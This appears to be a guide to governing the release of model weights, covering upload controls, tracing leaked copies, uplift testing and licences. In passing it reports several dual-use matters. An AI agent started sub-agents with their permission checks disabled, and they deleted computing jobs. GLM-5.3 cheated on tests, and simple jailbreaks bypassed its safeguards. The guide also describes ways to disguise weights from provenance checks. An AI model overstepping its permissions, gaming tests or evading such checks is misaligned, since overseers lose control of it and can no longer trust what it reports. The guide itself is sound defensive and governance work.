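The upload tool on the release server computes each file's hash and looks it up in the register. It refuses marked files and files that are not in the register. Refusing unknown files will annoy people, but it catches a marked model whose hash has changed. Filtering by web address is not enough, because the organisation's Hugging Face account and an employee's personal account use the same address. The release server should therefore hold only the organisation's login credentials, and other machines should be unable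 to upload with any account.

### What the companies and the EU Code list

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | A second employee approves each request for weights | Multi-party approval | Explicit authorisation of people and software |
| Outgoing data | Bandwidth limits | Restricted by default where models run | Rate limits on the output of interfaces to the weights |
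| Storage | Blocks on writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter | Encryption, detailed logging | Encryption, keys on a secure chip |
| Confidential computing | Not listed | Not listed | As appropriate |
| Staff | Only approved devices, hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts | Screening, training, monitoring for unusual activity | Background checks, training |

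Both companies present their lists as selections, so "not listed" does not mean that a measure is absent.

The April update of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) raised the recommended security level for misuse risks by adding measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. But Google DeepMind can still accept weaker security, for example if it matches the security of other models with similar capabilities, even if those models are poorly protected.

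Insiders are the main weakness for marked artefacts. Anthropic puts "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of its protections and defines them as people who have persistent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process weights. This probably describes most researchers who make and study altered models. Two-person approval and access logs still make theft riskier for these insiders, but Anthropic does not claim that these controls would prevent it.

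rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's next report, notes that Anthropic lists ten controls on weights and has redacted caveats on six of them. The blog also recounts an incident in which an employee's AI agent started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off. Automated monitoring did not cover them, and Anthropic found out only because one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. If a sub-agent had uploaded an adapter instead, nobody might have noticed. Anthropic has since added controls that it believes would very likely have blocked the bypass.

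### How marks get lost

Staff lose marks through routine work more often, in all likelihood, than through theft. Each way of losing one calls for its own check:

| Event | What happens to the mark | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | A label in the file name disappears | Compare the file's hash, which is unchanged, with the register |
| Format conversion | The converter may drop the header, and the hash changes | Load the weights, sort the numbers in each matrix and hash the result |
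| Quantising | The numbers change, so both kinds of hash fail | Subtract the base model and compare the remainder with the registered change |
| Merging | The adapter no longer exists as a separate file | The same subtraction |
| Copying to a personal account | The file leaves the systems that enforce the mark | Block the upload; search public sites; question the people who had access |

Sorting the numbers before hashing them helps because some converters rearrange a matrix's rows. It works only if the conversion keeps the same precision.

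For quantised and merged copies, let W be the base model's weights, Δ the registered change that made the marked model, and S the suspect file converted back to ordinary numbers. The check measures how closely the suspect's change lines up with the registered one:

c = ⟨S − W, Δ⟩ / (‖S − W‖ ‖Δ‖)

The formula multiplies the two changes number by number, adds up the results and divides by the sizes of the changes. A value of 1 means the changes point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. Without subtracting W, the comparison would flag every model fine-tuned from Llama, because they all look much like Llama.

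The method tolerates substantial rounding. If quantisation adds random errors ten times as large as Δ, c is about 1/√(1 + 10²), or 0.10. For an unrelated random change to an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, c would typically be around 1/√67,000,000, or 0.0001. But real fine-tuning is not random, and two teams that train on similar data may change the weights in similar ways. The security team should therefore first test some models known to have been fine-tuned independently and set its threshold above their scores.

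For adapters, the check has to compare the products BA, not the separate matrices. For any invertible r by r matrix R, replacing B with BR and A with R⁻¹A changes almost every number in the file but leaves BA, and therefore the adapter's behavior, unchanged. Someone can disguise full weights in a similar way by reordering the neurons inside a layer, so the investigator has to match the neurons up again before subtracting. These checks work well against careless people but are much less reliable against someone who knows how they work.

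A scan of company disks will not find a copy on a personal account. A search by hash may find the copy if it is public and unaltered, but not if it is private. The key service's records are then the best lead, because they show who decrypted the file. The owner can ask those people what copies they made, and should always do so before one of them leaves the organisation.

### Non-transferable learning and tamper-resistant training

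Machine learning researchers use "non-transferable" in a different sense, and confusing the two could lead someone to release a model that ought to stay. Non-transferable learning trains a model to work on approved data and fail on other data. The basic method, as Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025), in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, set it out, adjusts the weights θ to minimise

L_source(θ) − λ·L_target(θ)

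L_source is the model's error on the approved data, L_target is its error on the data where it should fail, and λ sets the balance between them. A company might use this to train an image classifier that works on its own photographs and misclassifies everyone else's. L_target can rise without limit, so training may never converge. Some methods avoid this by training the model to give specific wrong answers, for example by moving every label up by one. If the developer doesn't know what data to guard against, it can blur or restyle the approved images and train the model to fail on those.

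These methods can work while the recipient uses the model as delivered. But anyone who holds the weights can resume training and minimise L_target, which reverses the term the developer added. Early tests suggested that such models could withstand removal attacks by someone with up to 30% of the approved data, but a 2024 attack broke the restriction with less than 10% of it. Hong and colleagues tested five methods against 15 attacks and judged the methods' robustness unsatisfactory. Of the 11 papers they compared, four had tested further training on approved data, three had tested it on forbidden data, and none had tested both. Most of this work concerns image classifiers, so it offers little assurance about language models.

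Tamper-resistant training aims to keep a model's safeguards in place when someone fine-tunes it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that an attacker can undo current methods in minutes with dozens of training examples. The hardened models in *TamperBench* failed too. Casper and colleagues (March 2026) point out that an attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome even a defence that lasts thousands of training steps, far longer than the best defences last under outside testing. Methods that survive repeated fine-tuning also tend to damage a model's general knowledge and fluency. Few developers seem to rely on the technique. A November 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute lists open-weight releases from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, and records no tamper-resistant safeguards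 in any of them.

In research with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute found that filtering dangerous material out of the training data could be over ten times more effective against hostile fine-tuning than defences added afterwards. But a filtered model can still answer dangerous questions if the user supplies a relevant textbook or paper. Filtering is also no use for a helpful-only model that researchers keep to measure dangerous knowledge, because the model needs that knowledge for the test.

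Two other techniques would restrict where a model runs. Hardware locking would tie the model to certified machines, so the recipient could not run a copy elsewhere. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but existing systems can only handle models with tens of millions of parameters, around a thousandth the size of Llama 3 70B. Casper and colleagues expect both to suit niche uses at best. None of these techniques is currently a good reason to lift a non-transferable mark.

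### Tracing a copy that has left

Fingerprints and watermarks can help an owner find out where a copy came from, but they don't stop anyone from making or using it. A fingerprint is a pattern the model already has, such as the change Δ. A watermark is a pattern the owner adds, for example by training the model to give an odd reply to a secret phrase or by adding faint noise to its weights. If each authorised holder's copy has different noise, the noise may show whose copy leaked. Watermarks added to a model's text by separate software don't help here, because a person with the weights can switch that software off.

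Casper and colleagues cite evaluations in which common modifications (quantising, fine-tuning, merging or pruning) made watermarks in a model's output undetectable. Some noise patterns in the weights have proved more durable, though distillation or a combination of changes can still defeat them. Tests of whether one model descends from another don't need a watermark, but existing tests handle merged models poorly and can fail when someone deliberately hides a model's origin. The UK AI Security Institute compares these tools to fingerprinting in criminal forensics, which is useful even though a careful offender can avoid leaving prints. It thinks the main obstacle is getting the sites that distribute models to adopt the tools.

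An owner looking for ten marked artefacts among 5,000 new uploads needs 50,000 comparisons, far fewer than the millions needed to chart the ancestry of every model on Hugging Face. At a false-match rate of one in 10,000, that search would produce about five false matches, so the owner should confirm a match by another method before accusing anyone of a leak. A confirmed match gives the owner grounds to ask the site to remove the file.

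## Assessing uplift before release

An artefact without a non-transferable mark can still be too dangerous to send. Before it leaves, someone has to estimate its uplift, the extra harm it would help a person do. A request for an exception to a mark needs the same estimate. The work has six steps:

1. Name the harm and the actor. "Misuse" is too vague to test. "A student with no laboratory experience grows a virus" is specific enough, and the answer may be very different for a trained virologist.
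2. Choose the baseline, which is whatever that actor would use instead, such as a search engine or the best open-weight model available that week.
3. Test the artefact in the worst form a recipient could make of it. The tester removes the refusals, trains the model further and connects it to tools before measuring anything.
4. Compare the artefact with the baseline on the same tests, with the same tools and the same effort.
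5. Set a margin for error that covers both chance and the possibility that attackers will do better than the testers did.
6. Decide whether to send the artefact, restrict it or withhold it.

The team should write down the harm, the baseline and the largest acceptable margin before it runs any tests, because people readily find reasons to raise the margin once a popular model has slightly exceeded it.

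Step 3 adds worst-case testing after hostile fine-tuning to the ordinary safety test, which measures a model as its developer ships it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls such testing a crucial step for open-weight releases, because auditors who can only send prompts cannot assess what a modified copy would do.

### Absolute and marginal uplift

Uplift is a difference, so it depends on what one subtracts. Let P be the chance that the named actor succeeds:

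absolute uplift = P(with the artefact) − P(with no AI)

marginal uplift = P(with the artefact) − P(with the best substitute already available)

In an invented example, a novice completes a dangerous procedure 5% of the time with a search engine, 12% with the best public model and 13% with a new model. The new model's absolute uplift is 8 percentage points over the search engine, and its marginal uplift is 1 point over the best public model. Marginal uplift measures what this one transfer would change, so it suits decisions about whether to release the weights. Absolute uplift measures how dangerous such models have become, which matters to anyone planning defences, and other developers' releases don't lower it.

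The baseline for marginal uplift includes only substitutes the actor can get. A company's private helpful-only model is excluded because outsiders cannot use it. A hosted model counts only to the extent that the actor could get harmful help despite its safeguards, and its provider may soon fix those safeguards or withdraw the model. The best open-weight model, with its refusals removed, is usually the soundest baseline.

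### How quickly the baseline dates

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to score as high on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed closed models by 177 days.

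Overall scores hide differences between subjects. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) used a cybersecurity index from the research organisation Epoch AI and found a lag about twice as long as Raschka's. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its findings, including earlier estimates of the overall lag. AISI makes its own estimates for cybersecurity, most recently in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

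| Estimate by | Date | Subject | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Overall | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Overall | 93 days |

The overall lag has stayed at three or four months for a year, so the public baseline has been rising about as fast as the frontier. A comparison with a particular model can quickly go out of date. Barry's estimate rested on GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which was then the best open-weight model on the index. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days later, and AISI found that it performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three new simulated networks. Anyone who had measured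 an artefact against GLM-5.3 in October needed to measure it again in November.

The relevant lag depends on the harm named in step 1. For example, a reviewer might be assessing the hacking risk of a helpful-only version of a closed model that was at the frontier five months ago. By the overall estimate, open models passed it about two months ago, but by Barry's estimate, they will not match its hacking skills for another month or two. A reviewer who used the overall figure would clear the model too early.

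The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, reports a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones, possibly because models have seen some of the public questions in training. If so, public benchmarks overstate the substitute's ability and understate the artefact's marginal uplift. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so a company assessing an unreleased model may be more than 93 days ahead of the public.

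A lag is therefore useful for a first guess, but the decision needs a direct test against the best substitute on the day.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the best documented case, from August 2025, in which OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible before publishing it.

The team imagined an attacker with technical skill, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding the desired answers), the ability to collect harmful data, and millions of dollars to spend on computing. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch. They focused on biology and cybersecurity, and left out AI self-improvement because the model was far from a worrying level there.

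The researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without harming its general abilities. They also trained it in each field. For biology, it practised on specialist questions while browsing the web. For cybersecurity, it practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Assembling the biology data took more expertise than a novice would have, so the researchers regard the result as closer to an upper bound on what a novice could gain.

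They compared the model with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. In biology, they used a helpful-only version of o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against open rivals | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|
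| Practical know-how that is seldom written down | About equal to Kimi K2 | One point better |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 | Worse |
| Long answers on the stages of making a biological threat | No clear difference from any of the three | Worse |
| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | Significantly better | Worse |

The retrained model still fell short of human experts at debugging protocols. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, ran four more tests, on which the model matched o3 on average and beat DeepSeek R1 with browsing by about 3 to 5 points. In the fairer comparison, without browsing, at least one other open-weight model matched or nearly matched the released version of gpt-oss on most tests.

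In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

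Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same training or tools as gpt-oss, and they acknowledge that this underestimates what an attacker could do with those models. This exaggerates how much capability gpt-oss adds beyond its rivals, so it does not undermine the claim that it adds little. However, a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did, because the training sets were fairly small, the tools were simple, and nobody tried restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. SecureBio's comparison also left out Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which appeared after its analysis was finished, so the study's baseline was already partly out of date when OpenAI published it.

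The public could not use the helpful-only o3, so a score below it is evidence about gpt-oss's absolute capability but little evidence about its marginal uplift. The evidence on marginal uplift comes from the comparison with open rivals. From both comparisons, the researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already public but did not significantly advance the frontier. They write that the results "contributed to" OpenAI's decision to publish, for which OpenAI also considered threat models and safeguards. OpenAI was judging its own product, though it published enough detail for others to dispute the judgement.

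Few organisations can spend millions on one test, and most artefacts do not need it. For an adapter on a public model, a team could remove the adapted model's refusals, train it for a few days in the field of concern, and do the same to the best public equivalent. If the team has the budget to retrain only one of the two, it should retrain the artefact and treat the measured margin over the public equivalent as a probable overestimate.

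### How reviewers examined the open-weight releases of 2026

Outside reviewers have examined several stronger open-weight models since then, often after the weights were public. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, AISI tested it on 70 cybersecurity tasks at four levels of difficulty. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In July, the British and American institutes tested the hosted version of Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights, so their findings could have influenced the release.

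Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, citing safety. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly delaying weights for that reason, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). The company said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, but only the trained refusals are part of the weights.

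GLM-5.3's refusals turned out to be weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer, but other groups also found the model capable. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Irregular found that the model could complete some multistage attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes separate tests in which the model cheated by breaking its instructions. Cheating can inflate a capability score, so testers should also read the transcripts. OpenAI had guarded against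 cheating by blocking websites that contained solutions to its puzzles.

According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot measured how well the model could write working exploits and deliberately reduced that ability before publishing the weights. The company described this in October, when no outsider could yet check its figures. AISI later found that the model matched Claude Mythos 5 on simulated networks. The reduction may still have worked, since the original model might have done better, but the finding shows why a developer's account of what it removed is a poor substitute for testing the released model. The developer should also measure how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the missing skill.

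### Trials with people

All the tests described so far measure a model's performance rather than its uplift, which is how much it adds to what a person can do. The direct way to measure uplift is to give some people the model, withhold it from others and compare how many in each group succeed.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Earlier public studies had mostly asked people to write plans, and the few in real laboratories had ten participants or fewer. This trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. Participants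 worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), against five without (6.6%). For growing cells alone, the rates were 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

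This null result is evidence against the claim that in mid-2025 a chatbot could turn most novices into competent virologists, since nearly everyone failed with or without help. But the trial could easily have missed a smaller effect, such as a doubling of the odds of success, which would still matter for a rare and terrible harm. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40% in the two groups. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

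The trial shows less about the models of December 2026. Participants struggled to assemble DNA partly because the models gave them wrong sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because video is better for showing a technique. Newer models may have overcome these weaknesses. For example, Epoch AI reports that the best score on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, though assembling furniture is very different from culturing cells. Users have also become more practised. No participant had a model that an expert had retrained for the task, which is why Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

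The trial may now be more useful as evidence about the baseline. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year. If that still holds, anyone can now download a free model that gives roughly as much help as these novices got from the best closed models of 2025, or more.

Such trials are slow. The paper is dated February 18, 2026, almost six months after the last session on August 22, 2025. That is about twice the overall open-weight lag. An organisation can't run a trial for every release, but it can reserve trials for its most capable models and use quicker tests in between.

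Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, discussed earlier, is one of the quicker tests because it scores single answers. To estimate uplift, its testers ran equivalent web searches and judged whether the model's answer went beyond what a competent person would find in a similar time. Around a third of nearly 2,500 answers gave real help by this standard. The method covers many models and many kinds of harm with little effort, but it can't show that anyone would succeed with the model's help. Hong's participants could ask as many questions as they liked for eight weeks, and most of them still failed. Because the benchmark compares models with web search, it also doesn't measure marginal uplift over another public model.

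### An illustrative margin

The figures in this example are invented. A laboratory wants to send out two altered models, one built on an open-weight base and one on a closed base. It scores each model by multiplying accuracy by compliance, the measure from the safety gap study, and compares the result with the best public equivalent's score of 0.60.

| | Altered open model | Altered closed model |
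|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.68 × 0.95 = 0.646 | 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.81 |
| Best public equivalent | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Margin | 0.046 | 0.21 |
| 95% interval, 400 questions per rate | −0.02 to 0.11 | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| 95% interval, 1,600 questions per rate | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.18 to 0.24 |

The intervals come from the usual approximation for the product of two measured rates. With accuracy a, compliance c and n questions for each, the squared standard error of a score is

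SE² ≈ c²·a(1 − a)/n + a²·c(1 − c)/n

The squared errors of the two scores add up to the squared error of the margin. (The calculation assumes that the public model's 0.60 also reflects 95% compliance. If both models answer the same questions, their errors partly cancel and the intervals shrink.)

Suppose the laboratory decided in advance to accept a margin of up to 0.10. The closed model fails at either sample size. With 400 questions, the open model's interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant, but the interval also reaches 0.11, which is over the limit, so the model fails. With 1,600 questions, the difference is statistically significant, but the whole interval is below 0.10, so the model passes. The laboratory should therefore approve a model only if the top of the interval is below the limit. Approving any model without a significant difference would give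 the laboratory an incentive to run a small test.

The interval accounts only for chance. If the team thinks a skilled attacker could raise the open model's score by more than about 0.02, but could not do the same for the public equivalent, the result changes from a pass to a refusal. The limit of 0.10 has no scientific basis, because a margin on a multiple-choice test can't be converted into a number of attacks. The limit should be lower when the risk is a pandemic than when it is fraud, and lower for publication than for giving a copy to one trusted recipient.

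The baseline will also change. If someone publishes a model that scores 0.70, the closed model's margin falls to 0.11 even though the closed model hasn't changed.

### When small margins add up

A series of small steps can cover a long distance. Suppose every developer approves any model that beats the best public one by 0.046, and each approved model becomes the next baseline. After n releases the public level is

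0.60 + 0.046n

The fifth release brings it to 0.83, above the 0.81 of the closed model that the laboratory refused to send. Each reviewer could truthfully say that the release they reviewed was a small step. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any obvious jump, so they advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed for a year. The laboratory could measure all of the year's releases against the best public model of January 1 and require the total uplift to stay under 0.10, which would allow two steps of 0.046 but not a third. Another remedy is an absolute ceiling that applies however capable the public models are.

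Such limits restrain only the developers who adopt them, so critics can fairly object that refusing to send a model at 0.81 protects nobody once others have published models at 0.83. Before others publish, though, holding a model back gives defenders time that can be useful. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after the model was announced, the same researchers reported that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong skills. The count does not show how many of the flaws had been repaired by then, and Lee's Firefox result suggests that even a published repair can help attackers until it reaches users. Still, the defenders had a head start that they would not have had if the model had been published immediately.

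A sensible compromise is to use the marginal test below the ceiling and require a much stronger case above it, including proof that an equally capable model is already public and easy to get.

### Weighing the benefits

A model that provides some uplift may still be worth releasing, because the release may also do good. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* warns that restrictions could slow safety research, push investment abroad and leave the risks in place if other countries do not adopt similar rules. In cybersecurity, the same ability to find flaws helps both attackers and system owners.

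Few people have tried to quantify both the harms and the benefits of releasing model weights. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an essay from soon after the release of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, does so for open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. It estimates that such models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. Most of that comes from a small added chance, somewhat above 0.1% a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the essay says killed around 30 million people. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the damage is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, which the writer expects to exceed the ordinary economic benefits.

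Yet the essay concludes that such releases would probably do more good than harm. The writer puts the chance that AI systems take control from humans at roughly 30%, and thinks open weights reduce this risk by helping outside researchers and making the public more aware of what AI can do. On those assumptions, even a small reduction outweighs 100,000 deaths a year. But the size of the reduction is a guess, and the writer declines to campaign for such releases because the deaths are much more certain than the benefit. A commenter objects that safety researchers barely use the largest open models and work mostly with small ones, which would give most of the benefit at less risk. The writer accepts that the benefits would be substantially lower if companies gave researchers better access to closed models.

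For a single transfer, those two points matter more than the totals, because both concern whether a safer option would work as well. The requester should state who will use the artefact, what they will learn or build, and why a smaller model or supervised access would not be enough.

Reviewers should also measure the benefit of a release against the same baseline as the harm. If an adapter adds little danger because equivalents are already public, it probably adds little value for the same reason, though there are exceptions, such as when a researcher needs the exact weights to check a published result. The altered closed model in the example would be both valuable to researchers and dangerous because nothing public matches it.

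The assessor then passes the margin, its interval, the baseline date and the case for the benefits to whoever signs the decision. A refusal should include a date for a new comparison. Because public models are three to seven months behind, retesting every three months is reasonable for an artefact that people still want.

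## Checking licences and rights in what is sent

The sender may not have the right to share an artefact even if it passes the uplift assessment. An adapter may depend on a base model from one company, training text from another and answers from a third company's model, each under its own terms. Breaking those terms can lead to a lawsuit or oblige the sender to delete its own model. A careless transfer can also end legal protection for the sender's own trade secrets.

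### Tracing the chain

The reviewer starts from the artefact's register entry and works backwards through everything that went into it.

| Link | What to record | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Exact version and size, a saved copy of the licence, any use policy it refers to | Assuming that one licence covers a whole family |
| Training data | Each dataset's licence, and where its publisher got the material | Trusting the label on a repackaged dataset |
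| Outputs of other models | Model, provider, type of account, date, terms in force that day | Treating generated text as free of conditions |
| Code | Licences of the code sent with the artefact and of any code in the training data | Applying the code's licence to the weights |
| The artefact | Its own licence, the notices it must carry, any permission still missing | Leaving the licence blank |

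Licence terms can differ within a model family. *The Truth Was Never Gone* lists Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but the 3-billion-parameter version under a non-commercial research licence. Google released the Gemma 2 code under Apache 2.0 and the weights under its own terms.

By default, the author of a file keeps all rights to it, so a blank licence field does not give others permission to use it. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) used an adapter that scores harmful answers and found no licence on the adapter's model card, although the Gemma base comes with Google's terms. Anyone who wants to pass on such an adapter needs to ask its author and follow the terms for the base.

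Labels can also be wrong. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small language model that has an Apache 2.0 label and is part of 1,656 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Of the model's 21 declared training datasets, nine have no licence and three have share-alike terms, which require derivatives to keep the same licence. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) examined reused files in The Stack v2, a large collection of code for training models, and found that their stated origin differed from the one in an independent index more than 60% of the time. Over a quarter of the files with a misidentified origin had a different licence from the stated one.

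Software can catch some conflicts by comparing neighbouring links. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), for example, flags a non-commercial licence followed by one that permits commercial use, or a share-alike licence followed by any other type. But an unlabelled model in the middle can hide a conflict, so the reviewer should also compare every link with the final artefact. The trace often stops early, because only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data. When it does, the reviewer should record the data as unknown so that whoever approves the transfer knows this.

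### What the main licences require

| Licence | To pass on a copy | Naming | Limits on use | Duties for the next holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0, MIT | Include the licence text and keep the notices | None | None | The same notices |
| Llama 4 | Include the agreement and a notice file | "Built with Llama"; some models must have names that start with "Llama" | Use policy; special rules for very large companies and for the EU | The same agreement and use policy |
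| Earlier Gemma models | Include the agreement and a notice file; mark changed files | None | Prohibited use policy | Use limits, which the sender must put in an enforceable agreement |
| Kimi K2 | Include the MIT notice | "Kimi K2" on the screen of very large products | None | The same notice and display rule |
| Kimi K3 | Include the licence notice | "Kimi K3" on the screen of very large products | Large hosting businesses need a separate agreement | The same conditions |

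Apache 2.0 and MIT are the most common licences. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, counted 223 models under Apache and 63 under MIT among the 500 most downloaded on Hugging Face. They argue that Apache leaves no room for limits on use, because it grants broad rights and already lists every condition on redistribution. A developer who publishes a use policy alongside an Apache licence may therefore be unable to enforce it. Alibaba has such a policy for Qwen, but Qwen's licences and model cards don't mention it.

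Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) requires a separate licence for any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds rights to multimodal models, such as those that accept images, from people and companies based in the EU. A start-up in Paris that asked for an adapter to one of these models would have no licence to run the base model.

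Under Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, hosting a model for outsiders counts as distribution and triggers most of the same duties as giving them a copy. If Google terminates the agreement for a breach, the user must delete Gemma and everything derived from it. Meta's agreement requires deletion of the Llama materials but does not mention deleting derivatives, which belong to whoever made them.

The terms also change between versions. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announces that the newest Gemma models are under Apache 2.0, and Meta chose the same licence in August for Muse Glimmer, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Moonshot AI made its terms stricter. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, notes that Kimi K2's licence was MIT plus one display rule, for products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. The K3 licence is no longer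 called "modified MIT", and it also requires a company that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. All the group's revenue counts, so a large retailer with a tiny hosting business would need to sign.

### When an adapter or a distilled model is a derivative

Google's definition is the broadest. It covers "modifications to Gemma", "works based on Gemma" and "any other machine learning model which is created by transfer of patterns" from Gemma's weights or outputs to make that model perform similarly to Gemma. An adapter therefore counts, and so does a distilled student model that contains none of Gemma's weights. Outputs do not count, so a sender can release a log of Gemma's answers without the Gemma terms, but a student trained on that log to imitate Gemma is a derivative. It is hard to see how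 Google would enforce this against a recipient who had only the log and never accepted the terms.

The duties in Meta's licence apply to the Llama materials "or any derivative works thereof", a phrase the agreement does not define. Under a separate sentence, anyone who uses Llama or its outputs "to create, train, fine tune, or otherwise improve an AI model" and distributes that model must begin its name with "Llama". Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* treats a product built on Llama as a derivative work, but another model trained on Llama's outputs may not be one, in which case only the naming rule applies. These terms apply from Llama 3.1 onwards. The licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 restrict the use of outputs to train other models.

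It makes sense to treat an adapter file as a derivative of its base model, since complying requires little more from the sender than two text files and a name. Someone could argue that an adapter contains none of the base model's weights, and so is not a derivative work until a user merges the two. That argument is weak for Gemma, whose definition of a derivative includes modifications, and untested for Llama.

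The notice in Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* must accompany "all copies or substantial portions of the Software". A merged model clearly contains a substantial portion, but a separate adapter probably does not. The newer licence, reproduced on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, expressly permits people to fine-tune the model and "create derivative works from it". Its conditions on large businesses also apply to derivative works, which are again undefined.

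A distilled model can also be subject to two sets of licence terms. Chae and colleagues note that DeepSeek's distilled models come under both the MIT licence and the terms of the models DeepSeek started from. Anyone who passes on a distilled model based on Llama therefore has to follow Meta's terms too.

### Terms on the outputs of closed models

Providers of closed models restrict how customers may use their models' outputs. According to legallayer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and SpaceXAI all prohibit customers from using outputs to build a competing model. The terms for Google's models on Databricks, a data platform, forbid using outputs "to develop a similar or competing product or service".

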